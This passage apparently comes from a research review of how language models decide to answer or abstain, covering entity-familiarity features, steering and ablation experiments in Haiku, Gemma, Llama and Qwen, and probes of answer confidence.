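| Question | Logit of best answer | Inhibition | Logit of refusal | Answer's lead | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 | Refusal |
| Jordan's sport | 6 | 4 | 0 | +6 | True answer |
| Karpathy's paper | 3 | 2 | 2 | +1 | False answer |

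Without the inhibition, the false title's logit would be 1 lower than refusal's. The "known" features amplify the false title by 2 relative to refusal by lowering refusal's logit, not by raising the title's own. They don't directly affect the difference between the false title's logit and that of a paper Karpathy did write. On the Jordan question, the same inhibition allows the model to answer correctly.

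Lindsey and colleagues changed the features on several prompts:

| Prompt | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Activate "known" features | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | Inhibit "known answer" features | Sometimes gives a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | Activate "unknown name" features | Does not refuse |
| Batson's paper | Activate "known answer" features | Invents an answer |
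| Karpathy's paper | Strongly inhibit "known" features | Eventually refuses |

Four of the five results fit the account, and the researchers had labelled the features before running the interventions. The exception was activating the "unknown name" features, which should have helped to produce a refusal but did not. The interventions also had to be very large compared with the features' normal activity, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. In addition, the examples are successes from a method that gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

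### Known and unknown entities in open models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found related features in Gemma 2. They asked the base models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the rest.

They then used sparse autoencoders to break down the residual stream at the last token of each name, and gave every feature a score:

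separation = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it

A feature active on 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.75. Known-entity features were scored with the subtraction reversed. Ranking features by their lowest score across the four kinds of name picked out those that worked for all four. The best were in the middle layers. One known-entity feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and one unknown-entity feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

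The activity of these features had almost no correlation with the probability the model gave to each token, which suggests that they weren't merely responding to the less predictable tokens in unknown names. The researchers also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity feature was active on 53% of them in Gemma 2 2B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B, while the known-entity feature was active on 6% and 13%. The unknown-entity feature missed many songs that the models probably didn't know, although some of the titles may have matched older ones.

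Next, they added each feature's direction to the residual stream of the chat models and asked 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity direction made Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly every question, and could also make it refuse questions about well-known players. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly. In another experiment, they edited the weights so that no component could write in the unknown-entity direction, and refusals fell sharply. The effects were generally weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known-entity direction didn't reduce refusals at all.

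The two studies offer their strongest evidence for different halves of the mechanism. In Haiku, "known" features released answers, but "unknown name" features failed to stop one. In Gemma, the unknown-entity feature stopped answers, but the known-entity feature did little to release them. Ferrando and colleagues also needed large changes, about twice the length of the residual stream vector. With no change, Gemma said that Leo Barnhorst, an unknown player, was born in Berlin. At a strength of 200 it declined to answer, but at 500 it described him as a professional soccer player, although all the players in the dataset played basketball.

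The autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet their features changed refusals in the chat model. This is good evidence that the base model already distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and that chat training connects this distinction to refusal. This would also explain why Haiku guessed "pickleball" outside a chat.

Unknown-entity features also interfere with recall. Certain attention heads copy facts about a name to the end of the prompt. In Gemma 2 2B, adding the unknown-entity direction made these heads attend less to the name, even for known entities. The feature may therefore make a false answer less likely relative to abstention. But it may also weaken the true answer, which could make the false one more likely if the model answers anyway.

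### Later tests in other models

The clearest replication is *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), which tested Gemma-4-12B with questions about 42 well-known Polish athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. The familiarity direction was the average activation for well-known names minus the average for the obscure and invented names. Moving the residual stream along this direction towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Moving it towards "familiar" lowered refusals about the obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model fluently made up biographies instead.

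Random directions of the same size never caused a refusal, but they often ruined the text, so they are a weak control. The direction may also combine familiarity with related properties, such as fame or whether a person exists. Because Brzezinka changed the stream at every position, including during generation, the experiment doesn't show that the model normally bases its refusals on this direction.

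Some models don't seem to have this inhibition at all. The largest models that Brzezinka tested from three other families (Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3) each gave 1,600 answers without a single refusal. Probes could still distinguish real names from invented ones in these models, with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.93. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) reports a similar split between models that often decline to describe people they don't recognise and models that always produce a confident biography.

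In other models, inhibition may respond to a cue other than missing knowledge. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, gave Qwen3-1.7B 784 questions, including 153 about obscure facts that were probably in its training data. The model got about two-thirds of the obscure questions wrong but refused none of them. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions mentioned a year.

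Kazei also found directions in Qwen that turned most false answers into the opening words of a refusal. Only about a third of these openings led to a refusal, the same rate as when Kazei made the model start with those words. The opposite change turned most refusals into false answers but left correct answers intact. The directions therefore mainly control how a response begins. Kazei found no compact feature for false answers either, and says they occur when the model tries to answer by default but lacks a fact. Qwen's default would then be to answer, the reverse of Haiku's.

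A model can also detect an invented name and still answer the question. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B about places and people that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a probe perfectly separated these questions from questions about real things, but the model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented names. One autoencoder feature was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones. Amplifying this feature by a factor of up to 50 did not change the refusal rate.

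This seems to contradict Ferrando and colleagues, who controlled refusals in the same model. The features' positions may explain the difference. Galeone and colleagues amplified a feature in layer 22 of 26, whereas the most effective features in the earlier study were in the middle layers, where they could affect more of the network. A late feature may indicate that a name is unfamiliar without contributing to the refusal.

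An informal experiment, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, tested the Batkin example in the base version of the same model. It found no default refusal. Adding the 4,697 features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin raised the probability of "basketball" for Batkin from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the top answer. But some of those features represent what the model knows about Jordan, so adding them may have transferred the fact about basketball instead of releasing a suppressed guess. Removing the features from the Jordan prompt did no more damage than removing the same number of random ones.

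### What is known about the neurons

None of these studies identifies a set of neurons that produces this inhibition. Haiku's features come from a network trained to stand in for the model's neurons, and one feature may correspond to many neurons in several layers. Lindsey and colleagues used features because they considered most neurons to be mixtures of unrelated functions. Later work at Anthropic has weakened that view.

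Galeone and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, the activation of a single neuron in layer 15 distinguished invented names from real ones with 88% accuracy. However, ablating the 500 neurons in that layer that best separated the two kinds of name did not change the model's behaviour. These neurons could still matter as part of a larger group, because the signal is spread across many layers. Feedforward layers contributed 5.7 times as much to the signal as attention did, and each of the last eight layers added a similar amount, so ablating neurons in one layer would leave most of it in place.

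A better search would rank neurons by their signed effect on the gap between the answer and the first token of a refusal, then ablate the strongest across all layers. The ranking method would have to let attention change, which rules out RelP because it holds attention constant. The attribution graphs for Haiku do the same, so they would miss neurons that make the model attend less to an unfamiliar name.

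The over-compliance account suggests that H-Neurons may help release the inhibition on answering. Researchers could test this by scaling up the H-Neurons' activations and measuring whether the "can't answer" features become less active.

### Where a model's confidence comes from

A separate system that judged each answer after the model had produced it could serve as a defence against false answers. Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SCIURus*, found evidence that confidence depends mainly on the process that produces the answer. They studied eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. They sampled 32 answers to each question and trained a probe on the last layer to predict the proportion that were correct, using the probe's output as their measure of confidence.

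In one experiment, they blanked out the subject of a question, such as "Terence Blanchard", then restored the model's original activity at one location at a time. If the same parts of the network produce the answer and the confidence, each restoration should recover the same fraction of both:

(*m*_restored − *m*_blank) / (*m*_original − *m*_blank) = (*p*_restored − *p*_blank) / (*p*_original − *p*_blank)

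Here *m* is the probability of the right answer and *p* is the confidence. If restoring a location recovers half the lost probability, it should also recover half the lost confidence. In most cases, this rule explained more than 60% of the variation in *m* between locations.

In tests that set whole attention or feedforward layers to zero, layers that affected accuracy tended to affect confidence too. This relationship was looser, explaining a median of 33% of the variation, but it was statistically significant in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset.

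This fits the finding that unknown-entity features reduce attention to a name, since reduced attention alone could lower both accuracy and confidence. But two groups of neurons in the same layer could have different functions. The probe is also an external measure, and the model's abstention may not depend on the same information.

The restoration experiment excluded questions on which the right answer had a probability of 5% or less, so it provides little evidence about confident errors. Teplica and colleagues suggest that in some of those cases the probe's confidence may follow the model's most probable answer even though it is false. Inhibition that depended on this kind of confidence would then be lifted during confident errors, when it is most needed.

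### A brake compared with a defence

The circuit protects against hallucination by favoring abstention over answering when the model lacks knowledge. Removing the unknown-entity direction made Gemma 2 2B refuse far fewer questions about things it didn't know. When Brzezinka steered Gemma-4-12B towards "familiar", the rate of coherent answers about obscure and invented athletes rose from 27% to 100%. This evidence applies only to features and directions in models that abstain.

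This inhibition responds to missing knowledge, not to falsehood. A model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is Australia's capital is still very familiar with Australia, so the inhibition should be off and the model should give the wrong answer. The inhibition can also block true answers. Gemma-4-12B refused 52–64% of questions about real people but only 3% of questions about real cities, which looks more like caution about biographies than a test of knowledge.

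Part of the inhibition isn't specific to missing knowledge. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, used 213 sets of closely matched questions to compare refusals about nonexistent things with refusals of harmful or private requests. In six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar (1 would mean identical directions). A probe trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy. Son and colleagues conclude that the decision to refuse forms first and later layers specify the reason. Weakening the shared part to get more answers might therefore also weaken safety refusals.

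Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that comes closer to detecting errors. It separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73 on questions that Gemma 2B's chat version did answer, and it was also active on text about undisclosed or unknown information. The feature could reflect uncertainty about a particular fact, but some of the errors involved unfamiliar names, so familiarity may account for part of the result.

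Unlike an immune response, which strengthens as the threat grows, the "can't answer" features weaken as the "known entity" features, which act as the amplifier, become stronger. In the Batkin graph, the "can't answer" features also respond to the chat format and the name, but there is no sign that they respond to the sport the model is about to guess.

The evidence that these features generalize is mixed. The same features work for players, films, cities and songs, so they are much broader than a suppressor for one class of words. But in tests by Galeone and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B refused 40% of questions about obviously invented names and only 13% of those with plausible details, such as who signed the "Treaty of Valmora".

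A default brake and a defence that detects falsehoods should therefore behave differently in several situations:

| Situation | Default brake | Defence that detects falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar name, false guess | Stays on, so the model declines | Suppresses the guess |
| Familiar name, missing fact | May release a false answer | Suppresses the false answer |
| Familiar subject, mistaken belief | Releases the false answer | Suppresses it, if the model has any evidence against it |
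| Unfamiliar name, correct guess | Blocks a true answer | Leaves it alone |

A brake that responds to missing knowledge needs much less information than a defence against false answers, because it doesn't have to evaluate the answer. To check for a defence as well, researchers could run the matched selectivity test on many questions about the same well-known people. A brake that depended only on the name would be equally weak before true and false answers. If the "can't answer" features were more active before false answers, the model would be using information about the specific fact. Researchers could then test whether the features respond to a failure to recall the fact or to the falsehood of the answer.
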